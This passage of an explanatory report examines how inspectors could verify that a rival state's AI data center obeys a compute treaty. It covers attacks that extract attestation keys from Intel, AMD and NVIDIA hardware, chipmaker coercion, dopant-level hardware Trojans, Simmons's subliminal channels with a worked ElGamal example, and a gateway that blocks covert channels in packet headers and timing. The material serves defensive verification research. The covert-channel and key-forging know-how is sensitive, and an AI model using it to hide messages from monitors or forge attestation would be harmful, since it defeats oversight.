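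These statements match what the makers had promised. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, explains that a cloud company usually both owns the hardware and runs the software that manages the virtual machines. SEV-SNP is designed to protect virtual machines from that software, but it relies on the company not to tamper with the hardware. This makes sense for a bank that rents servers, because a cloud company has little to gain from soldering devices onto its own machines. The June operator has a great deal to gain from doing so, which means that SEV-SNP relies on the party that the inspector suspects.

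| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | One-time access to a memory module | About $10 | Broke AMD's attestation | Updates that check for duplicate addresses |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Device on DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Broke SGX and SEV-SNP | Out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Device on DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key | Out of scope |
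| TEE.fail (2025) | Device on DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel certification key, and signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine | Out of scope |
| BadFuse (2026) | Control of the server's firmware, with the case closed | None beyond the server | Root secret of an AMD processor | AMD saw no need for action |

### One stolen key and a thousand servers

If the inspector checks only that an up-to-date Intel processor signed each report, the operator could use one extracted key to forge reports for all 1,000 machines in the facility, without ever running the approved software on them. The key could come from a server bought for the purpose and kept in another city.

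Shared secrets are another way that an attack on one machine can compromise others. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose nodes all hold the same master key in protected memory. They extracted one node's private key and used it to obtain the master key, which gave them access to the whole network's confidential data. A log whose nodes all shared one signing key would have the same weakness.

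The inspector can limit how a stolen key can be used by keeping a list of processors. Each processor has a permanent identifier, which appears in its attestation report or in the maker's certificate. Sakurai proposes that the organisation in charge of the machines sign a certificate for each identifier, so that a verifier can reject reports from any other machine. The verifier would then also reject reports signed with a key stolen from an unlisted server, because the maker's certificate ties the key to that server's identifier. The check added about five milliseconds per report, or some five seconds for the June facility's 1,000 servers.

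Chip makers have similar schemes. AMD can give a registered cloud company a signing key that shows which company a report comes from, and Intel lets owners sign certificates for their own machines. All these schemes, including Sakurai's, assume that the organisation is honest and guards its machines properly. In the June facility, the operator is the suspect, and its certificate would show only that the machine belongs to it. The treaty's secretariat would have to issue the certificates, after its staff had seen the servers.

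The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closer to this. According to Sakurai, several independent organisations jointly keep a signed, append-only register of where each chip is. They add a machine only after costly checks, such as a visit by members, and a majority vote. Sakurai considers this process burdensome for ordinary companies, but two rival states would probably want one at least as strict.

Physical inspection of the servers isn't enough if the operator can extract a key with the case closed. Shen and Qin reported such an attack in May 2026, on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD had designed these chips so that a break of old firmware wouldn't endanger newer versions. Each chip has a root secret, s_255, and derives a secret for every lower version number by hashing:

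s_{v−1} = H(s_v)

In simplified terms, firmware with version number 10 receives s_10, from which it can compute s_9 but not s_11. Shen and Qin extracted the root secret using only software, so they could forge reports for every version, including ones AMD hasn't released yet.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first stage of the attack as an old problem that 2021 firmware had already fixed. When Shen and Qin reported the second stage, which they call BadFuse, AMD's reviewer saw no need for action because the second stage depends on the first. That argument is reasonable for a customer whose cloud company keeps its firmware up to date. It is much weaker against an owner who can reinstall the older firmware, extract the secret and then restore the current version, all without breaking the seals on the case. The attack requires restarts, so reset counts and electricity meters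 could reveal it, but only if inspectors were already monitoring them. An agreement would do better to exclude this generation of processors.

### What revocation can repair

A maker that learns of a stolen key can revoke its certificate, and verifiers will reject new reports signed with it. This works well after an academic discovery, because the researchers tell the maker, but a state that extracts a key for its own use keeps the theft secret, and nothing in its forged reports would reveal it. Even when someone reports a leak, Sakurai notes, the maker may take some time to act, so he wants the organisation that issued the machine's own certificate to be able to revoke it immediately.

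Revocation also means the inspector must decide whether to trust old reports. Suppose the inspector learns in September that the operator has stolen keys. If the operator had to log every report, and the witnesses signed the log heads in June, nobody could have added a forged June report in August. But the operator may have had the keys since May, and the June reports could be forgeries logged on time. Unless the inspector can date the theft, every report signed with those keys is doubtful.

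Updates fix a different kind of fault. In 2025 AMD fixed a flaw that let an administrator load malicious microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. AMD says a virtual machine can use its attestation report to confirm that the server has the fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* announces updates for a later flaw in some Zen 5 products. After a security update, a processor signs with new keys, so keys stolen from the old version are no longer useful.

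None of this stops an interposer attack. The operator can steal the new key the same way as the old one because the memory encryption hasn't changed, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel says no microcode update can change it. They expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Baker and colleagues warn that an agreement relying on security features in AI chips might have to replace insecure chips, which would be by far the most expensive remedy for a large data center.

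### What a state can do that a university can't

A state could employ dozens of people like Tarnovsky and give them microscopes, tools for altering circuits on a chip, and years to work. It could also buy equipment that records every memory channel at once.

Spare hardware may matter even more. Suppose a method of extracting a key works on one chip in ten and destroys the others. A university group with three chips has a 27 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9³), while a state with 50 has a 99.5 percent chance. The state can then use more chips to improve the method until it works almost every time, before trying it on a server that inspectors have listed.

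The operator can also work undisturbed. An intruder in a rented data center has to get past guards and finish before anyone notices, but the operator employs the guards and can remove servers for a week under the pretext of repairs. Jacob and colleagues needed two to three hours with a machine, which would be hard for an intruder to get but easy for the operator.

The list of processors still makes the operator's work much harder. To hide training on all 1,000 servers behind forged reports, the operator would have to extract 1,000 keys. If that took a team two days per server, 20 teams would need 100 days, and many technicians would know about it. The operator could avoid this difficulty by extracting the keys before the inspectors' first visit. Sakurai assumes that nobody has tampered with the machines beforehand, and suggests resetting the stored platform information when the machines go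 into service. Inspectors could insist on this reset where the hardware allows it, and carry it out themselves.

### Guards, seals and sealed boxes

Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, argue that TEE threat models cover some physical attacks, such as reading memory modules after removal, but that an attestation report contains no evidence that the surroundings prevent other physical attacks. They propose to provide that evidence by matching the report with a TPM quote that a cloud provider has signed. For the June facility, the evidence about the surroundings has to come from people and equipment that the operator doesn't control.

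The strictest arrangement is a room that neither side can enter alone. It would stop interposers and dissection while both sides kept to the rule, but it would slow routine work. If one in a hundred of the 1,000 servers needed a new part each month, inspectors would have to attend ten repairs a month. Joint guarding is much easier for a small room, such as one holding the five nodes of an attested log. That would protect the log's signing keys, but the reports about GPU jobs would still come from servers outside the room.

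Seals are cheaper but have a poor record. In the 1990s, Johnston and Garcia at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested 94 kinds of security seal and found quick, inexpensive ways to defeat every one. Better seals exist, and a server seal can have random patterns that inspectors photograph and compare, but the parties to an agreement shouldn't rely on any seal until a hostile team has tried to defeat it.

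Inspecting seals is also more effective with the list of processors. Without the list, the operator needs only one key from one machine to forge reports. Even if that machine is in the June facility, checking 30 random seals out of 1,000 has only a 3 percent chance of including it. With the list, the operator has to open 100 servers to forge reports for 100, so the same check has a 96 percent chance of including at least one opened server, as calculated for the TPM seals.

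Cameras can show who approached a rack and when, so a seal has to withstand tampering only during the minutes that the recording doesn't account for. But a camera in the operator's building is vulnerable to tampering, as a server there is. Its recordings need signatures, the signing key is in a device that the operator can reach, and a power cut could stop the recording while someone tampers with the rack. The witnessed log would also need to include hashes of the recordings, and inspectors would have to treat a missing hour of footage much like a broken seal.

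Inspectors could also take servers away at random and examine them in their own laboratory. If they removed ten a month from the June facility, and the operator had left interposers or altered chips in 100 of its servers, they would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one in the first month and about a 96 percent chance within three months. They would find only changes that were still in place. An operator who copied a key in May and removed the interposer the same evening would leave nothing inside the server to find, though the seal may still show that someone opened it. The operator would also want to erase its secrets from each server before handing it over, and inspectors would have to make sure that it didn't erase evidence too.

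A tamper-responding enclosure has sensors in its walls that detect drilling or opening. When they are triggered, the device immediately erases its keys, with no need for an inspection. Banks have used small modules with this protection for decades to guard their keys. Certification doesn't guarantee that tamper protection works. In 2008 Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, at the University of Cambridge, got past the protection of two approved card payment terminals with tools as simple as a paper clip.

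An enclosure for a GPU server is harder to engineer than one for a payment terminal. Eight GPUs at one kilowatt each produce eight kilowatts of heat, so the walls need openings for large flows of air or liquid, as well as for power and network cables, and an attacker could try to get in through any of them. Technicians also have to replace failed parts, and a false alarm that erased the keys would take all eight GPUs out of service until inspectors returned to register new keys. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures and tamper-proofing inside the chips among the problems that still need research.

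## Whose chips and keys does each method depend on?

An enclosure that keeps the operator out of a server does not protect against the companies that made the chips inside. Those companies install the keys and write the firmware before the server reaches the facility, and they answer to a government that may be a party to the agreement. The table shows whose honesty each method depends on.

| Method | What must be honest | Who controls it | What a dishonest holder could do |
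|---|---|---|---|
| Signed log | The key that signs the log heads | The operator | Rewrite any entry that no outsider's log head covers |
| Witnessed log | At least five of the seven witnesses | The states and bodies named in the agreement | Sign two conflicting logs, if three witnesses cooperate |
| TPM quote | The TPM, its certificate and the first boot code | The makers of the TPM and of the server's firmware | Certify an ordinary software key as a TPM's, or record false hashes at start-up |
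| Runtime measurement | The Linux kernel, the list of approved hashes and the TPM | The operator, the software's distributor and the TPM's maker | Leave files out of the log, or approve a malicious program |
| CPU TEE | The processor, its firmware and its certificate | The processor's maker, such as Intel, AMD or China's Hygon | Sign a report for a virtual machine that never ran |
| GPU attestation | The GPU, its firmware, its certificate and the reference values | The GPU's maker, such as NVIDIA | Sign a report for a GPU that doesn't exist, or approve altered firmware |

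The two kinds of log don't require trust in any particular chip maker, because the operator and the witnesses can generate their own keys on computers they choose. The other four methods need a key that belongs to a chip, and the inspector has to trust the chip's maker about which keys do.

These methods also build on one another, so a full record of the June job might depend on Infineon in Germany for the TPMs, on Intel and NVIDIA in the United States for the processors and GPUs, and on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures NVIDIA's chips. These four companies may not be independent of one another. A government with power over both Intel and NVIDIA could obtain matching false reports from them, just as one parent company could control several witnesses.

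### How a maker could sign for a machine that never ran

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists dependence on the chip manufacturer as a serious limitation of current TEEs, alongside their weakness against physical attack.

During production, the chipmaker burns a secret into each chip's fuses, which can be set only once, and the chip derives its signing keys from that secret. Intel has described burning two secrets into each SGX processor and keeping a copy of the one used for attestation. With that copy, Intel can calculate a processor's certification key and prepare the certificate without contacting the machine.

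It signs the firmware. Since the chip rejects firmware without the maker's signature, whoever holds the firmware key decides which code produces the reports.

It also runs the certificate services, which certify each chip's key, publish reference values and list the keys that verifiers should no longer accept.

A government that could direct the maker could get a valid signature on a false report in several ways. The easiest is to generate a key on an ordinary computer and have the maker certify that it belongs to a genuine chip. Recording each chip's public key at installation, as with the TPMs, would defend against this. The agreement could also require makers to enter every certificate in a witnessed log, so that everyone could see a second certificate for the same chip.

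If the maker kept a copy of the chip's secret, neither defence helps, because the government can derive the recorded key from that copy. An operator that had to extract keys from 1,000 servers might need months, but a maker with the stored secrets could calculate them all in seconds.

The maker could also sign firmware that reports the approved hashes regardless of what it loads. On chips that use DICE or a similar method, the altered firmware would produce a different key, and the inspector would notice. The maker would avoid this detection by instead altering the code permanently built into the chip.

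No public case shows a government forcing a maker to sign a false attestation report, but governments have claimed similar powers. In February 2016 an American judge ordered Apple to help the FBI bypass the protections on an attacker's iPhone, which required software that only Apple could sign. Apple refused, and the government withdrew its request after finding another way in, so no higher court ruled on the question. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. A maker would fear losing customers if such help became known, but a government can order secrecy, and perhaps only a few employees would have to take part.

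### American keys in China, and Chinese keys

If the June facility is in the United States and uses Intel and NVIDIA parts, a Chinese inspector receives reports from companies that the operator's government may be able to direct. So every signature could be valid even if the operator trained a model all month.

If the same parts are in a Chinese facility, an American inspector has less to worry about, because the Chinese operator has no authority over NVIDIA and would have to attack the chips. But the operator has reason to distrust the parts. The American government could have NVIDIA sign reports of a forbidden job that never ran, or revoke the certificates of all 8,000 GPUs just before an inspection. A neutral state judging the accusation couldn't tell from the signatures which side was lying.

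Chinese parts reverse these positions. China's standards include a trusted cryptography module that serves much the same purpose as a TPM but uses Chinese algorithms, such as SM2 for signatures and SM3 for hashes. Hygon, whose first processors used a design licensed from AMD, offers confidential virtual machines with certificates that lead back to Hygon's own root key. Huawei would be in a similar position with its Ascend chips. Because the algorithms are public, an American inspector could check the signatures, but would have to trust a Chinese company about which chip made them.

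The Chinese government made its own distrust public on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and told NVIDIA to explain the risk of back doors and submit supporting documents. NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no back door that would let anyone access or control them remotely, and the regulator published no technical evidence of one.

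Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Senator Tom Cotton introduced a chip-tracking proposal, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025 to combat smuggling, and that the White House called for work on location checks that July. In one method, a trusted server sends a signal to the GPU, which replies with its signed identity. A reply within 10 milliseconds would mean the GPU is at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal can't travel faster than light. But anyone with a copy of the GPU's key could reply from somewhere else.

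The Chip Security Act's requirements have varied. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which draws on a congressional committee's press release, describes location verification as one of its main provisions. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and accepted existing security practices instead.

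A proposed US measure would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. By early December 2026, all the lawmakers whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. NVIDIA had meanwhile announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits.

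A location check can't by itself falsify the record of a job. But a Chinese official could worry about the H20 without finding a hidden back door in it, because the bill would openly require functions that serve American policy.

Chinese data centers will probably come to rely less on American keys. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Senate passes bill that forces AI chipmakers to prioritize sales* noted in October 2025 that Beijing had banned its biggest technology companies from buying NVIDIA's latest chips. Eastland adds that NVIDIA has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026. If each country runs its AI on domestic chips, inspectors on both sides will face the harder case, in which the operator's government has power over the chipmaker.

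### Open designs and shared keys

One remedy is to publish the design of the part that holds the keys. OpenTitan is an open-source security chip that Google and several partners developed. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is an open block of circuitry that companies can build into larger processors. Ansari's survey lists both as candidates for a proposed "guarantee processor", which would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with an AI chip and monitor all instructions and data going in and out. Ansari warns that this processor would be a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much it would slow the AI chip.

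Experts from both sides can study an open design for mistakes and back doors, but they still need to know that the factory built that design. Publishing the design also doesn't change who installs the keys. If NVIDIA builds a Caliptra block into a GPU, the block's secret still comes from NVIDIA's production process.

Control over firmware is easier to share. Caliptra can require a signature from the machine's owner as well as one from the maker, and an agreement could let the inspector's side provide the second signature. Baker and colleagues suggest it may be possible to revoke the maker's key and give the inspector sole power to approve firmware. The operator would then worry about malicious updates from the inspector, so requiring both signatures seems safer.

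The two sides could also install the device secret together. Each would load a random number into a new chip in the other's presence, and the chip would compute

s = H(a ‖ b)

Here *a* comes from the operator's side and *b* from the inspector's. Neither side could calculate *s* without the other's number, and the maker would have no copy to hand over. The chip must also be unable to reveal *s*, for example through a test connection that the maker left in place. Joint installation prevents only forgery done outside the chip. A chip that the maker designed to report false measurements would still sign them with the jointly installed key. Existing GPUs already have their secrets in fuses, so only new GPUs could use this remedy.

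### Taking chips apart

Specialists can check what a factory built by grinding or etching away a chip layer by layer, photographing it with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the design. This destroys the chip, so they can check only a sample. For the June facility, inspectors might pick 30 of the 8,000 GPUs. At $30,000 each, the destroyed GPUs would cost $900,000, compared with $240 million for all 8,000. As with the server seals, a sample of 30 would very probably include an altered GPU if a tenth of the 8,000 were altered.

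The examiners also have to recognise the change. A hardware Trojan, a malicious alteration to a circuit, can be extremely small. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2018; first presented in 2013) describes Trojans made without adding any wires or transistors. Manufacturers add traces of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to determine how it conducts. By changing the dopants in selected transistors, the researchers could permanently fix the transistors' output without changing the visible layout.

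Researchers altered a random number generator based on Intel's published design so that it could produce numbers with only 32 unpredictable bits instead of 128, yet it still passed standard tests of randomness. If a chip used such a generator to create its own attestation key, an attacker would have to try only about 4.3 billion possibilities to find the key.

Some changes are hard to see even without unusual dopants. Chip designers assemble circuits from a library of standard cells, small blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, examined microscope images of four chips with nominal feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. In all four, they found pairs of cells that looked the same but performed different operations, often with one cell giving the opposite output of the other. These pairs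 were most common in the 28-nanometre chip.

Dorschel and colleagues then used these cells to design a back door that would give an ordinary program administrator-level powers on Ibex, an open processor core that OpenTitan uses. An examiner with images like those in the study would see nothing wrong, however many chips were in the sample. Microscopy that reveals dopants might distinguish some of the cells, but the researchers expect it to be costly and difficult across a whole chip. They recommend that designers avoid the ambiguous cells, which should have little effect on a chip's size or speed.

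This defence works only against someone who swaps one standard cell for another. Dorschel and colleagues assume an honest designer and concede that no practical defence exists against an attacker without limits. The June operator's government might influence both the designer and the factory. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the American standards agency NIST, places the risk of Trojans mainly in design and manufacture, before an inspector sees the chip. Leading AI chips also have features far smaller than 28 nanometres, and NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors.

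The two sides must also agree on what counts as a finding. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, by the blockchain software company Flashbots, asks what an examiner should compare a chip with and why anyone should believe the result. The forum post *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* discusses testing examiners by giving them some deliberately altered chips. It leaves open what should happen if an examiner misses one, or reports a Trojan in a chip that nobody admits to altering. It also suggests examining chips in public, like a vote recount.

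*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for checking chips from design through manufacture and concludes that none provides sufficient protection on its own. Besides dopant changes, the dangers include malicious design blocks bought from other companies and silicon swapped inside the package. Nobody can patch such changes after installation. The paper recommends several layers of checks, carried out by neutral bodies and strictest for the most critical chips.

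### Makers in third countries

Chips from a neutral country would avoid a direct choice between American and Chinese keys, but a foreign government could still secretly control the supplier. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. Its customers bought rigged machines partly because they trusted Switzerland, but the CIA secretly owned the company for decades, at first jointly with West German intelligence.

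A government can also recruit or pressure a company's staff. An expert quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* warned that even moving production to the United States wouldn't remove this risk. Makers elsewhere depend on foreign equipment and customers. The Match Act, which lawmakers attached to the same American defence bill, would have the administration negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking machines to China and then impose controls beyond American borders. A state with that much influence over a neutral country's industry might also try to use that influence to obtain keys.

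Third-country makers are more useful in combination. If a report needed signatures from separate chips made in India and Brazil, for example, a forger would need to compromise both makers. But the chips would have to measure independently, or both might sign the same false information.

### Should anyone try to build a chip that both sides trust?

Cankaya recommends that researchers "strongly" de-prioritise general-purpose processors and AI chips that two rival states could both trust. Each side would need evidence that the chip contains no hidden flaw, and the dopant research shows that such evidence is hard to get. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Even securing a supply chain for one country's own use takes years. To avoid that delay, he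 proposes that each side use its own processors and cross-check the results.

Baker and colleagues are almost as critical of current chips. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. They expect that, without a major effort, security features in AI chips will have irreparable flaws that operators can exploit. But they think such an effort, which could extend to replacing millions of chips, "may be feasible on longer timeframes", perhaps after states have started with simpler methods. They also allow that existing features might turn out to be secure enough. The potential benefit is large because a chip can report directly on its code and data, whereas outside devices have to infer them.

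Replacing four million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The extra cost could be much lower if chipmakers built secure designs into new generations, since companies replace their GPUs every few years anyway. The timeline might resemble that for on-chip metering, for which Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development and another four years to reach widespread use.

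Much of the disagreement is about timing. For an agreement that has to start within a year or two, Cankaya's advice looks right, because neither new chips nor a reliable way to check them would be ready. It is less convincing as a reason to stop the research. According to Baker and colleagues, someone would first have to scan a chip and show that its layout matches the published design. That may become possible for a small security chip made with older technology and easily distinguishable cells. It would be much harder for a GPU with 80 billion transistors, and a trusted security chip beside the GPU would still depend on it for any information that doesn't pass through the connection between them.

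## What can inspectors check without trusting the operator's chips?

Cankaya describes an alternative to a jointly trusted chip, in which each side uses its own processors and checks the other's. This approach has a precedent in nuclear arms control. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests, including underground ones. Small underground explosions are easier to detect with seismometers nearby, so each country wanted stations on the other's territory. The host would control the land around a station and the lines that carried its data abroad.

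### A seismometer on a rival's soil

Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The monitoring state needed seismic data that the host couldn't forge, because otherwise the host could test a bomb and send an earlier recording that showed no test. Encrypting the data would prevent this, but then the host couldn't check whether the monitoring station's messages also contained military secrets.

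*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a compromise called authentication without secrecy. The monitoring station adds an agreed pattern to each reading and encrypts the two together. In the paper's example, the reading has 48 bits and the pattern is 16 zeros. The monitoring state decrypts the message and accepts it only if the zeros appear, so a message invented by the host has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being accepted.

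An ordinary cipher uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The host can't have this key in advance, because a host with the key could forge messages, so it has to let each message leave before reading it. A public-key cipher uses separate keys for encryption and decryption. The encryption key stays inside the station, while the host gets the decryption key at the start and reads every message before forwarding it.

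Simmons then showed how the station could be used to cheat. Suppose it secretly has two encryption keys, and the host's decryption key turns the output of either one into the same reading. The station uses one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1. The host decrypts the message and finds the reading it expected. The monitoring state encrypts the reading again with both keys and sees which result matches the message. The trick doubles the number of valid messages, so a forger's chance rises to 1 in 32,768. Each reading carries one hidden bit, and ten bits are enough to identify one missile silo among a thousand.

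Digital signatures can hide much more. In a scheme by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal, the signer picks a random number *r*, computes *x* from it, and solves this equation for *y*:

m = u·x + r·y (mod p − 1)

Here *m* is the message, *p* is a public prime number, *u* is the secret signing key, and *x* and *y* form the signature. "Mod p − 1" means only remainders after division by p − 1 count. If the station uses a hidden number in place of *r*, anyone who knows *u* can recover it. For example, with p = 23 and u = 7, the message 19 and the hidden number 3 can give the signature x = 10, y = 5. The monitoring state computes 7 × 10 = 70, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 22. It then computes (19 − 4) ÷ 5 = 3, the hidden number. The host doesn't know *u*, so it sees only a valid signature. With realistic numbers, the hidden message can be as long as the open one.

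The host therefore has to read the message and also control every free choice in how the station produces it. A later paper by Simmons, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), reported a solution that chains several authentication channels together. Each party has to trust only the part it contributed, and nobody can forge data undetected unless all the parties conspire. The paper assumes that the sensors already work and covers only tampering with their data.

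### Signed data in today's treaties

Later systems used these ideas. Draelos, in *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification*, described a module that signed treaty data with the US government's digital signature standard. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 hasn't entered into force, but its monitoring stations are running. According to *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations*, a station needs data authentication to be certified.

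Someone also has to manage the keys, and Craft proposed a system for this in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*. In April 2026 the CTBTO, which runs the network, held *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*. The programme covers generating keys and installing certificates on the devices that digitise seismic signals, and states nominate the people who attend. If a host's own staff manage a station's keys, the station's signatures protect the data against tampering in transit better than against tampering by the host.

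The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, uses surveillance cameras to check that nuclear material stays where a state says it is. Newer cameras have tamper-indicating housings and three layers of cryptographic protection. An active tamper sensor guards the part that contains the image sensor and the secret keys. In 2016, the IAEA counted more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities.

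Johnston, Timmons and Warner argued in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering* (2007) that seals and standard encryption don't protect this data well enough, particularly against physical and electronic attacks. Johnston had co-authored the study in which researchers defeated 94 kinds of seal, so the criticism deserves some weight.

A host can usually let inspectors read seismic data, but an AI company's network traffic is harder to share because it contains customers' prompts and perhaps the weights of its models. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes a partial solution from nuclear arms control, a device called the Red Box. It lets the host review the data and black out parts of it, while the monitoring side can still check that the rest is authentic. The AI proposals reveal even less, sending the inspector only hashes.

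### One packet through the gateway

Cankaya and colleagues presented the Secure Gateway Device at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. One would sit on each data link between the facility and the outside world, at a point where the traffic isn't encrypted. Suppose a server in the June facility answers a user's prompt and sends the word "Hello" in a packet, a small unit of network data. The packet's payload is the word plus about 200 bytes of formatting, and its headers tell the network where to deliver it.

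1. **Header cleaning.** Some header fields have no fixed value. For example, a server can choose the 32-bit number at which a connection starts counting its data, so an operator could hide four bytes of a secret model in each new connection. A part called an active warden overwrites such fields and keeps a table of the changes so that replies still arrive.
2. **Re-timing.** The gaps between packets can also carry a message, so the warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
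3. **Hashing.** The inspector's processor hashes the payloads of an agreed number of packets together. The packets continue to the user, and only the hash goes to the inspector, over a separate optical fibre.
4. **Copying the hash.** A passive splitter on that fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives. The operator computes the same hash from its own record of the traffic and compares the two.

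The new header values have to be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack connections. But if one side chose them, it could hide a message in them, as Simmons's station did with *r*, so the two sides produce them jointly. Each side commits to a random number, and then both reveal their numbers. The two numbers are combined into a result whose bits are 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the operator contributes 1011 and the inspector 0110, the warden uses 1101. The two sides prepare these values in bulk beforehand to avoid delaying packets.

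The simplest splitter consists of glass fibres fused together, so that light entering one leaves through two. It has no chip that could contain a back door, and both sides can examine it under a microscope. Other parts called optical isolators stop either side from sending light back up the line. The design deals with the possible abuses as follows:

| Part | Possible abuse | How the other side would notice |
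|---|---|---|
| Active warden | Writing a hidden message into the headers | Both sides know the agreed random numbers and can compare them with the output |
| The inspector's hash processor | Sending the operator's secrets instead of hashes | The operator recomputes every hash |
| The operator's re-timer, which stops the hash processor from signalling through timing | Changing the hashes | The inspector's equipment compares the hashes before and after |

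Each side still needs a processor of its own that it trusts, but neither has to trust the other's.

The inspector could try to guess short messages from their hashes, as with unsalted log entries. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin could recover sensible text of fewer than about seven tokens (words or parts of words) within a month. They suggest preventing this by putting at least ten tokens in each message or by covering many packets with each hash, with 100 packets per hash being enough to eliminate the problem.

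### Producing the data behind a hash

The inspector learns nothing from the hash of the "Hello" packet until someone checks the data behind it. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token each, and the server answers two prompts with 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash then covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The operator records which answers the hash covers, so it knows which prompts and answers to produce if the inspector challenges the hash in August.

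In Cankaya's system overview, the sealed evaluation environment for these checks is inside the operator's own data center, so that confidential data never leaves the site. It contains at least three small computer clusters with different supply chains. The operator trusts one, the inspector another and a third party the third. The check works like this:

1. The inspector sends the challenged hash over a one-way link. The sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end has no laser.
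2. The operator supplies the original traffic, its description of what the traffic contained, and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
3. Each cluster hashes the traffic, compares the contents with the description, and reruns the declared computation.
4. Each cluster then tests whether the job followed the agreement's rules, for example whether it was inference with a permitted model.
5. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short result in an agreed format leaves the room, and both sides receive it.

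Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which neither side might be able to secure fully. Cankaya proposes that a small, trusted computer give such a chip the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer. A compromised chip couldn't simply return that answer, because it wouldn't have been given it.

A check can fail in three ways. If the operator can't produce matching data, the check fails outright. If the rerun gives a different result, the two sides investigate the cause. If the clusters' results differ, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

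The inspector's cluster could also cause a disagreement on purpose. The inspector would then learn one bit about the confidential data from whether a result comes out, much like the hidden bit in Simmons's seismic messages. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate.

### The job log becomes a claim

A gateway gives the inspector a primary record that doesn't depend on the scheduler. The inspector's own processor records a hash of everything that crosses the boundary, and the operator's job log has to be consistent with those hashes. An administrator can still rename "pretraining-run-7" to "chat-serving-prod", but the operator then has to produce a month of chat traffic that matches hashes the inspector already has. Deleting an entry leaves hashes with no corresponding job in the log.

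Cankaya and colleagues assume that a GPU can generate 2,000 tokens a second and that each token leaves in a 200-byte message. At that rate, the June job's 8,000 GPUs would send 3.2 gigabytes a second, or about 8.3 million gigabytes in 30 days. A training run needs to send out very little until it ends. The operator could fill the link with invented answers, but they would have to pass a check that re-runs the declared model.

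Monitoring several gateways could reveal more than monitoring one. Cankaya suggests that for inference the monitored unit could be as small as a few hundred GPUs, because a served model can run within such a group. If the June facility had 25 groups of 320 GPUs, a training run on all 8,000 would have to exchange its intermediate results through the gateways between groups, and that much traffic would be hard to explain as serving. But for a declared training run, the monitored unit might have to include the whole cluster, or the inspector would need taps on the much faster links inside it.

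### What it would cost

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator would have to store 1,260 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) for a year's traffic from 100,000 GPUs at full speed. At €500 per 28-terabyte disk, the disks would cost about €22.5 million, which they put at less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. The inspector would store about 200 petabytes of hashes. These figures assume the most wasteful case, with one token in each packet and a separate hash for every packet.

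On the same assumptions, the June job would fill about 300 disks, which would cost roughly €150,000. If each hash covered 100 packets, the inspector's share would shrink from 1.3 petabytes to 13 terabytes, which fits on one disk. A programmable chip that costs about $4,000 could hash the traffic of all 100,000 GPUs using roughly an eighth of its circuitry, so hashing isn't a bottleneck.

### What could still get past

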